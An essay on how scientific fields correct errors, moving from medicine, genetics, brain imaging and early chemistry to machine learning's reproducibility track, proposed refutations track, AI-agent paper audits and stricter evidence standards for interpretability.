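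The Choosing Wisely lists seem to have done more where a hospital or clinic acted on them. *The Impact of Choosing Wisely Interventions on Low-Value Medical Services* (Cliff, Avanceña and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 131 articles. Active programmes, such as changing an electronic order form or giving doctors feedback, usually reduced use of the targeted service, while publishing the recommendations alone seldom did. Hospitals are more likely to write up a programme that succeeded, so the review probably overstates how often active programmes work.

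### Genetics gives up the candidate gene

In the 1990s and 2000s, geneticists who wanted to explain a common disorder usually started with a gene they guessed was relevant. For depression, they might choose a gene involved in the brain chemical serotonin and compare how often a variant of it occurred in a few hundred people with and without the disorder. Later studies failed to confirm many findings from these candidate-gene studies. *A Comprehensive Review of Genetic Association Studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) found 166 reported associations that researchers had tested at least three times, only six of which had held up consistently.

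Some genetic studies tested whether a variant has an effect only under certain conditions, for example whether it causes depression only in people who have had stressful lives. Duncan and Keller (2011) reviewed ten years of this work in psychiatry and found that 96% of the first reports were positive, but only 27% of replication attempts were.

The alternative, the genome-wide association study, uses a chip to read hundreds of thousands of variants at once and tests each one, so researchers don't have to guess the right gene. At the usual 5% threshold, a million tests of variants with no effect would give about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divided 0.05 by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants, and accepted only results with a p-value below 0.00000005. Few variants have effects large enough to pass that threshold in a small sample, so research groups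 had to pool their patients. In 2007 a British consortium compared about 14,000 patients, each with one of seven diseases, to 3,000 healthy people and found 24 strong associations.

Journals also raised their standards. *Behavior Genetics* announced in 2012 that it would normally publish a candidate-gene finding only if the study was large enough and either included a direct replication or passed the genome-wide significance threshold. It would also accept careful replications of other researchers' findings. Large consortia had by then been producing solid results for about five years, so the rule mainly helped to end a practice that already had a better alternative.

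Candidate-gene studies lasted longest where genome-wide studies were slowest to succeed. In 2013, a genome-wide study of depression with about 9,000 patients found nothing, so researchers who liked candidate genes could say that the large studies had failed too. In 2018, a study with more than 135,000 patients identified 44 regions of the genome linked to depression.

The next year, Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) published *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression Across Multiple Large Samples*. They tested the 18 genes that depression researchers had studied most, in samples of between about 62,000 and 443,000 people. As a group, these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes picked at random. Their paper appeared 12 years after the British consortium's paper and 16 years after the best-known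 claim about serotonin, stress and depression, which was based on data from 847 people.

Genetics had no comparison group, so nobody can say how fast candidate-gene studies would have declined without the new chips or without the journals' rules. But the order of events suggests that the chips mattered most. Critics had pointed out the poor replication record by 2002, yet researchers kept running small studies until they had a more productive method. The new method also required pooling data, and groups that joined a consortium shared credit for its discoveries, so researchers could drop the old method without hurting their careers.

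### Brain imaging and the dead salmon

A functional brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each one for a change in activity. This creates the same problem as testing a million genetic variants. Statisticians had developed corrections for it by the early 1990s, but many researchers kept using uncorrected tests with a strict-sounding threshold of 0.001.

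In 2009 Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented a poster showing how testing many voxels without correction can produce false positives. They put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans in the ordinary way. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the uncorrected threshold, and a few of those formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain. About eight would be expected by chance, and random scanner noise can easily produce more. The apparent activity disappeared under either of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons.

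The dead salmon study involved no new mathematics, but anyone could understand it, and nobody could argue that the brain activity it detected in a dead fish was real. By the team's account, between 25% and 40% of published brain-imaging studies were using tests uncorrected for multiple comparisons when the team presented its poster. By the time the team won an Ig Nobel Prize in 2012, the share had fallen to about 10%.

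The change was fast, but the team could not show that the salmon demonstration caused it. Reviewers and editors were already under pressure from other criticism of brain imaging. Switching was also easy, which is probably why the demonstration worked as well as it did. The standard software already included the corrections, so researchers could keep the same scanner, data and research question.

Lieberman and Cunningham (2009) argued that the strict thresholds used in these corrections make researchers miss real effects, and recommended a looser threshold combined with a minimum cluster size of ten voxels. The objection is fair, since a study with 20 people may have little chance of finding anything after a strict correction. But *Cluster Failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested a similar rule of thumb on scans of healthy people at rest, who were divided at random into groups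 that should not have differed. The rule gave at least one false cluster in 60–90% of the analyses.

Some of the official corrections failed as well. Methods designed to keep false positives to 5% produced them up to 70% of the time, partly because they relied on wrong assumptions about how noise spreads between neighbouring voxels. One popular package also had a programming error that had gone unnoticed for 15 years. Most of the field had adopted a better standard within a few years of the salmon study, but had not checked whether the software met it. Eklund's team at first suggested that the problem cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, but later withdrew that figure, and Nichols put the number closer to 3,500.

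### Ammonia from air and gold from the sea

Early twentieth-century chemists corrected one famous error within months but left another in place for decades. In *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, an essay that draws mainly on two popular histories, von Hippel attributes much of the difference to the economic stakes.

In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the most eminent chemists in Germany, announced that he had made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. Ammonia was valuable for making fertilizer and explosives, and Ostwald offered his process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks. BASF had a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, repeat the experiment. He got a few drops of ammonia, then nothing. Bosch eventually found that the iron Ostwald had used to speed up the reaction sometimes contained a little iron nitride. The nitrogen in the ammonia came from this impurity and not from the air, so the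 reaction stopped when the impurity ran out.

Ostwald complained that BASF had used a "newly hired, inexperienced, know-nothing chemist". But he couldn't make the process work at BASF either, and withdrew the patent application. About nine years later Fritz Haber, a less prominent chemist, found a method that worked. Bosch repeated it successfully, and BASF opened the first factory in 1913.

Von Hippel gives two reasons why Ostwald's mistake did not last. BASF was going to pay for the process and build a business on it, so it had to be blunt about whether the process worked. Chemists are also expected to specify the temperature, pressure and catalyst, so if someone else uses the same ones and gets a different result, at least one of the two has made a mistake. A social scientist whose result fails to replicate can more easily blame some difference between the participants or settings.

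Haber's later work provides a contrast. After the First World War, he tried to extract gold from seawater to help Germany pay its reparations. He relied on an 1878 article that put the concentration at 65 micrograms per litre, or about a gram of gold in every 15 cubic metres of water. His laboratory developed a method that would have been profitable at that concentration, and backers fitted out a laboratory on an ocean liner. In 1923 Haber measured the water at sea and found a concentration more than 10,000 times lower, which meant that a gram of gold would have required over 150,000 cubic metres of water.

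The 1878 estimate, also in chemistry, was as easy to check as Ostwald's ammonia result, but it went uncorrected for 45 years. Few people had a financial stake in it before Haber. This supports von Hippel's first reason more than his second, because controlled conditions let people find an error but don't give them a motive to look.

Practical importance isn't enough to speed correction either. Tight blood sugar control mattered to thousands of patients, yet hospitals kept using it after a large trial found that it increased deaths. An intensive care unit could hardly notice the extra deaths, and its budget and reputation would have been much the same whether or not it stopped. BASF, by contrast, could soon see without any statistics that its vessel contained almost no ammonia, and it would have lost money by ignoring this.

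## What machine learning has tried

BASF tested Ostwald's process because the company was about to pay for it. Machine learning researchers seldom have such a strong reason to repeat someone else's experiment, so conferences have tried to encourage replications by publishing them. AI agents have recently started doing some of the checking. Some interpretability researchers also want stricter standards of evidence for claims to have explained a model.

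### Publishing replications

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at the ICLR conference in 2018. Participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce its results and reported what happened. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes the early rounds as valuable mainly for teaching, and some university courses built their whole curriculum around them.

Replications earn little credit in a field that rewards novelty, so the challenge's organizers gradually gave them more recognition. They published the early reports in *ReScience*, a journal for reproducing computational research, and in 2023 moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a more prestigious journal. The challenge held its own conference at Princeton in 2025 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

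Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the track considers only studies that TMLR has already accepted. The challenge's committee then mainly checks whether the study fits the track. TMLR reviews papers year-round, so authors have time to answer objections, which a conference's fixed timetable often doesn't allow.

The track is equally open to confirmations and failures, which addresses the selective publication described earlier. Unlike the main track's "Negative Results" category, it doesn't require a result to be surprising, so it could publish a second or third test of the same claim.

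The website of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, due to be presented in Sydney on 10 December. Four concern interpretability. Two of these independently try to reproduce the same work on bilinear MLPs, a type of network that researchers try to explain directly from its learned weights. One of the two won an Outstanding Paper Award. The third examines sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the fourth examines a way to make CLIP's visual explanations clearer. Another paper, on safety, revisits a defense meant to stop people from using AI to edit photographs of someone's face.

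None of the 16 is about attention weights or Shapley values. Submissions have to concern papers published in leading machine learning venues since 2025, so a team that repeated the 2018 saliency test on medical scans would not qualify unless it was testing a recent paper. The cutoff encourages early corrections, which seem to work better than corrections made after a paper has become a standard reference, but it excludes replications of the methods that have stayed in use longest.

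The track is also tiny compared with the main track, which accepted over 300 times as many papers in 2025. The organizers describe growing recognition for people who run replications, which was their goal, but this doesn't show that anyone has dropped a method because of a replication.

### The proposed track for refutations

Some papers are misleading even though anyone can reproduce their numbers. For example, critics of the forecast that image and text generators would soon degrade accepted the experiments but objected to their set-up. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore proposed a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The track would accept failed reproductions and papers that challenge an assumption, a proof or the conclusion drawn from a sound experiment.

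Reviewers would judge a critique by whether it is rigorous, addresses a central part of the original paper, helps correct the record, and concerns influential work. They would reject complaints about minor details or about who deserves credit for an idea. Researchers whose work is criticized would have a special role in the review, and the conference would link each published critique to the paper it criticizes, as journals do with corrections. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a pilot first. They compare their idea to the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021, when it decided that its ordinary review criteria gave people too little reason to do such work.

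The link is probably the most useful part, because most authors who cite a refuted paper never mention the refutation, and a link would reach some of them while they are looking at the original. The reproducibility track's call for papers includes neither a link nor a role for the original authors. The track's papers appear in TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's.

The track might attract quarrels, or organized campaigns against well-known researchers. A refutation may also be wrong, as the first version of the critique of "Ensemble everything everywhere" partly was. Schaeffer and colleagues hope that strict criteria and several rounds of discussion with the original authors would limit both problems. But because the criticized work would have to be influential, a critic who finds a badly tuned baseline in an obscure paper would still have nowhere prominent to publish until other people had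 built on that paper.

In 2020, the ML Retrospectives workshops at ICML and NeurIPS invited researchers to correct mistakes in their own earlier papers. They also accepted papers that pointed out conflicting claims or poor practice in a research area. The workshops made it more respectable to admit a mistake, but they relied on researchers to volunteer.

NeurIPS discussed the proposal for a refutations track in a 2025 panel called *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*. The track it added the following year is for reproducibility, though the two overlap more than their names suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues had illustrated their proposal with a critique of a paper that ICLR 2025 had chosen for a talk. The paper was about min-p, a rule for picking each next word from a language model's predictions, and they argued that its evidence didn't support its central claim. The Machine Learning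 Reproducibility Challenge gave an Outstanding Paper Award to a critique of min-p by three members of the team, so at least some refutations can get recognition without a new track.

### Checking papers with AI agents

Volunteers can't repeat the experiments in thousands of new papers a year. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, asked people to try repeating them with coding agents. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) lists the dates as 15 July to 2 August and the prizes as including one for the best falsification or negative result.

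Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required each agent to test a paper's main claims one at a time and publish a logbook with all its scripts and results. If a paper had no public code, the agent had to rebuild the experiment from the paper's description. It could run a small-scale version, labeled a "toy", only when a proper one was infeasible. It could also replace a commercial model with a similar open one if the commercial model wasn't the paper's main contribution. An automated judge then checked the logbooks.

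SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, audited the 168 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for talks. It downloaded the code, models and data and compared the results with the text, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used fewer resources in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, which won the Best Paper Award in the new NeurIPS track. Their system, AuditOwl, checks a paper against its code for discrepancies.

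| | Hugging Face and alphaXiv | SAI | AuditOwl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,226 from ICML 2026 | 168 selected for talks at ICML 2026 | 100 from NeurIPS 2025, chosen at random |
| Method | Repeating or rebuilding experiments | Running the authors' code | Comparing the paper with its code |
| Papers that passed the strictest standard | 266 with every claim reproduced | 8 with over 80% of claims reproduced | 8 with code for every result traced |

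Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 51% of the papers in the open challenge had at least one verified claim, and 23% had at least one that was false or in dispute. Neither figure measures the share of claims that are true. The agents extracted 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper, and a paper with one false claim and 15 verified ones counts towards both figures. Many claims stayed unresolved because files were missing or the test was too small.

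The agents found real errors, and several authors confirmed them and began corrections. One paper had a flawed theorem about robustness. In another, the code trained the model towards a different goal from the one in the paper's theory. In a third, filler tokens had distorted the test scores. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed falsifications were wrong.

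Competition may have encouraged hasty verdicts. According to a recount posted in reply to the runner-up, ProCreations, the winner filed 363 logbooks in the 19 days, with 1,770 claims verified, 160 falsified, three tested at toy scale and eight left inconclusive. The winner's 3,863 points fit a rule of two points for each verified or falsified claim, one for a toy test and none for an inconclusive one. If that was the rule, entrants had no reason to prefer positive results, an improvement on ordinary publishing, but they did have a reason to avoid marking claims inconclusive.

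Two sources give different totals for the SAI results. 机器之心 reports that 34 of 105 complete reproductions confirmed more than 40% of a paper's claims and eight confirmed more than 80%. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same 34 and eight, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The second version is more likely to be right because it is more specific, but the difference matters little, since 34 is about a third of either total and eight is less than a tenth.

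How SAI counted unfinished experiments matters much more. SAI reproduced 28–30% of the claims in the median paper, but 42–50% when it left out experiments that it hadn't run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Much of the apparent failure therefore reflects the limits of the audit. SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost a median of about $8,900 per paper and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive one.

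Other failures come from the papers themselves. Four papers relied on models that are no longer online, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. Another paper reported that its method trained 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%.

AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies across the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Most were missing code or differences between what a paper described and what its code did. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of these and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. This is a low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't show how many problems AuditOwl missed. To help measure such misses, *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects the problems that users had reported on the code pages of 1,149 recent papers, so a tester can see whether an AI auditor finds the same ones.

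AI checkers now miss few errors of known kinds. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested them on economics papers that evaluate public policies. The best model of early 2025 found about 30% of the errors, while the best in July 2026 found 99% in papers with a single error. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year. These errors all belong to a fixed list of types, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the checkers find mistakes that nobody has thought to list.

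Audits at this scale need public code and data. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) could check 4,452 articles because five economics journals had published the files behind them. They flagged discrepancies in 3,460. About 38% of the ICML talks that SAI audited had no public code. Authors who expect an audit may even have a reason to withhold their code, unless conferences treat missing code as a fault.

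Agents can also check a paper before anyone else reads it. In January 2026, ICML offered authors feedback from a Google system on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour. Reviewers never saw the feedback, so authors could fix mistakes without embarrassment. These checks reduce reviewers' work, but they can't correct papers already in use.

AI agents may also be less reluctant than people to withdraw a claim. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. Unlike many of the people who run such agents, they had no job applications to worry about.

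### Correct numbers that measure the wrong thing

An audit can confirm a paper's numbers without testing whether they support its conclusion. Suppose a paper reports that a new SAE scores well on spurious correlation removal with 500 features switched off. An agent runs the benchmark on the SAE, gets the same score and marks the claim as verified. But in Chanin's audit, better SAEs tended to score lower on that test, so the score, though accurate, is no reason to think the SAE is good.

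Defenses against adversarial examples have the same problem. Most of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 audit would probably have passed a faithful rerun of their original evaluations, because the reported results were accurate. The attacks used in those evaluations were too weak, and showing this required someone to design a new attack for each defense.

Agents could run more demanding tests if people asked for them. In the open challenge, agents were told to reproduce a paper's claims, and they mostly did that. An organizer could instead tell them to add a comparison with a linear probe when reproducing any SAE paper, or with a randomly weighted network for any paper on saliency maps. Few researchers have a career reason to run these follow-up tests, and agents make them much less work. But a person still has to decide which comparison would count against the claim.

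### Stricter evidence for explanations

Interpretability researchers have begun to propose standards for testing explanations of models. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that an explanation is a statistical conclusion from limited data and researchers should test it like one. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Some of the model's internal activity still appeared to track whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could partly predict whether it was.

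A standard correction for multiple tests removes the weak correlations, as it did for the salmon. The harder cases are results that are far better than chance but no better than those from a random network. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn that the numbers for "awful" go with bad reviews. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend running the same analysis on random versions of the network and comparing the results.

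Suppose a probe identifies positive reviews with 80% accuracy in a trained network, where guessing would give 50%. A researcher repeats the analysis on 19 copies of the network with random weights, which average 68% and never exceed 72%. If training made no difference, the trained network would have only a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest, so the researcher can reasonably conclude that training matters. But training accounts for only about 12 percentage points of the 30-point gap over guessing. When Méloux and colleagues applied a test of this kind to probes, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller.

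To answer narrower questions, researchers can reset one block of layers and leave the rest intact, or compare the finished network with a copy from partway through training. Biologists can't easily build a brain that has the right anatomy but has learned nothing, but AI researchers can make a random network in seconds, so it's hard to excuse a paper that doesn't compare its results against one.

Méloux and colleagues call this test a low bar. It can show that an explanation depends on training, but several incompatible explanations may pass it. Suppose a network flags a message if either of two internal detectors responds, and both respond to every threatening message in the test set. The data then fit "the network uses detector A" and "the network uses detector B" equally well. Switching off A changes nothing because B still works, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that A plays no part.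 The researcher has to switch off the detectors both separately and together, because testing more messages of the same kind wouldn't help.

They also want researchers to declare which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. For example, someone who claims that a saliency map shows what a chest X-ray classifier relies on could promise that the map will predict, to within five points, how much the score changes when any region of a scan from a new hospital is covered. Other people could then show the claim to be false. Carlini complained that InstaHide's inventors had never said anything so definite. The declaration also makes it harder to defend a failed explanation by saying that it was meant for something else.

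By this standard, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control a model. Some researchers have the more ambitious goal of finding the one algorithm that a network really runs. Méloux and colleagues doubt that the usual data can identify it. Researchers with that goal can still accept the tests, since an account of the true algorithm should predict what the network does.

The proposal addresses the lack of an agreed test of success in interpretability, but it is a position paper that nobody has to follow. The idea of comparing a method with a random model predates the proposal, yet most of the fetal ultrasound studies described earlier left the comparison out. Reviewers could change this quickly by asking for it, as they came to expect AutoAttack results for image defenses.

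### Causes that nobody has addressed

Each of these measures helps people find or publish faults. They do little for the eye doctor or insurance analyst who uses an explanation method and never reads a machine learning paper. Someone could spend an afternoon adding warnings to the SHAP and Captum pages that such people might read, but no conference is responsible for those pages.

The measures also don't address regulators and managers who ask for "an explanation" without saying what it is for. Hiring committees and funders decide how much running a replication helps a researcher's career, and a NeurIPS award influences their decisions only indirectly.

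Finally, an audit doesn't provide a better method, and geneticists mostly kept running candidate-gene studies until they had one. Linear probes can already replace SAEs for detecting a known concept, but a hospital team that wants to see why a classifier flagged a particular scan has no equally clear replacement for a saliency map.
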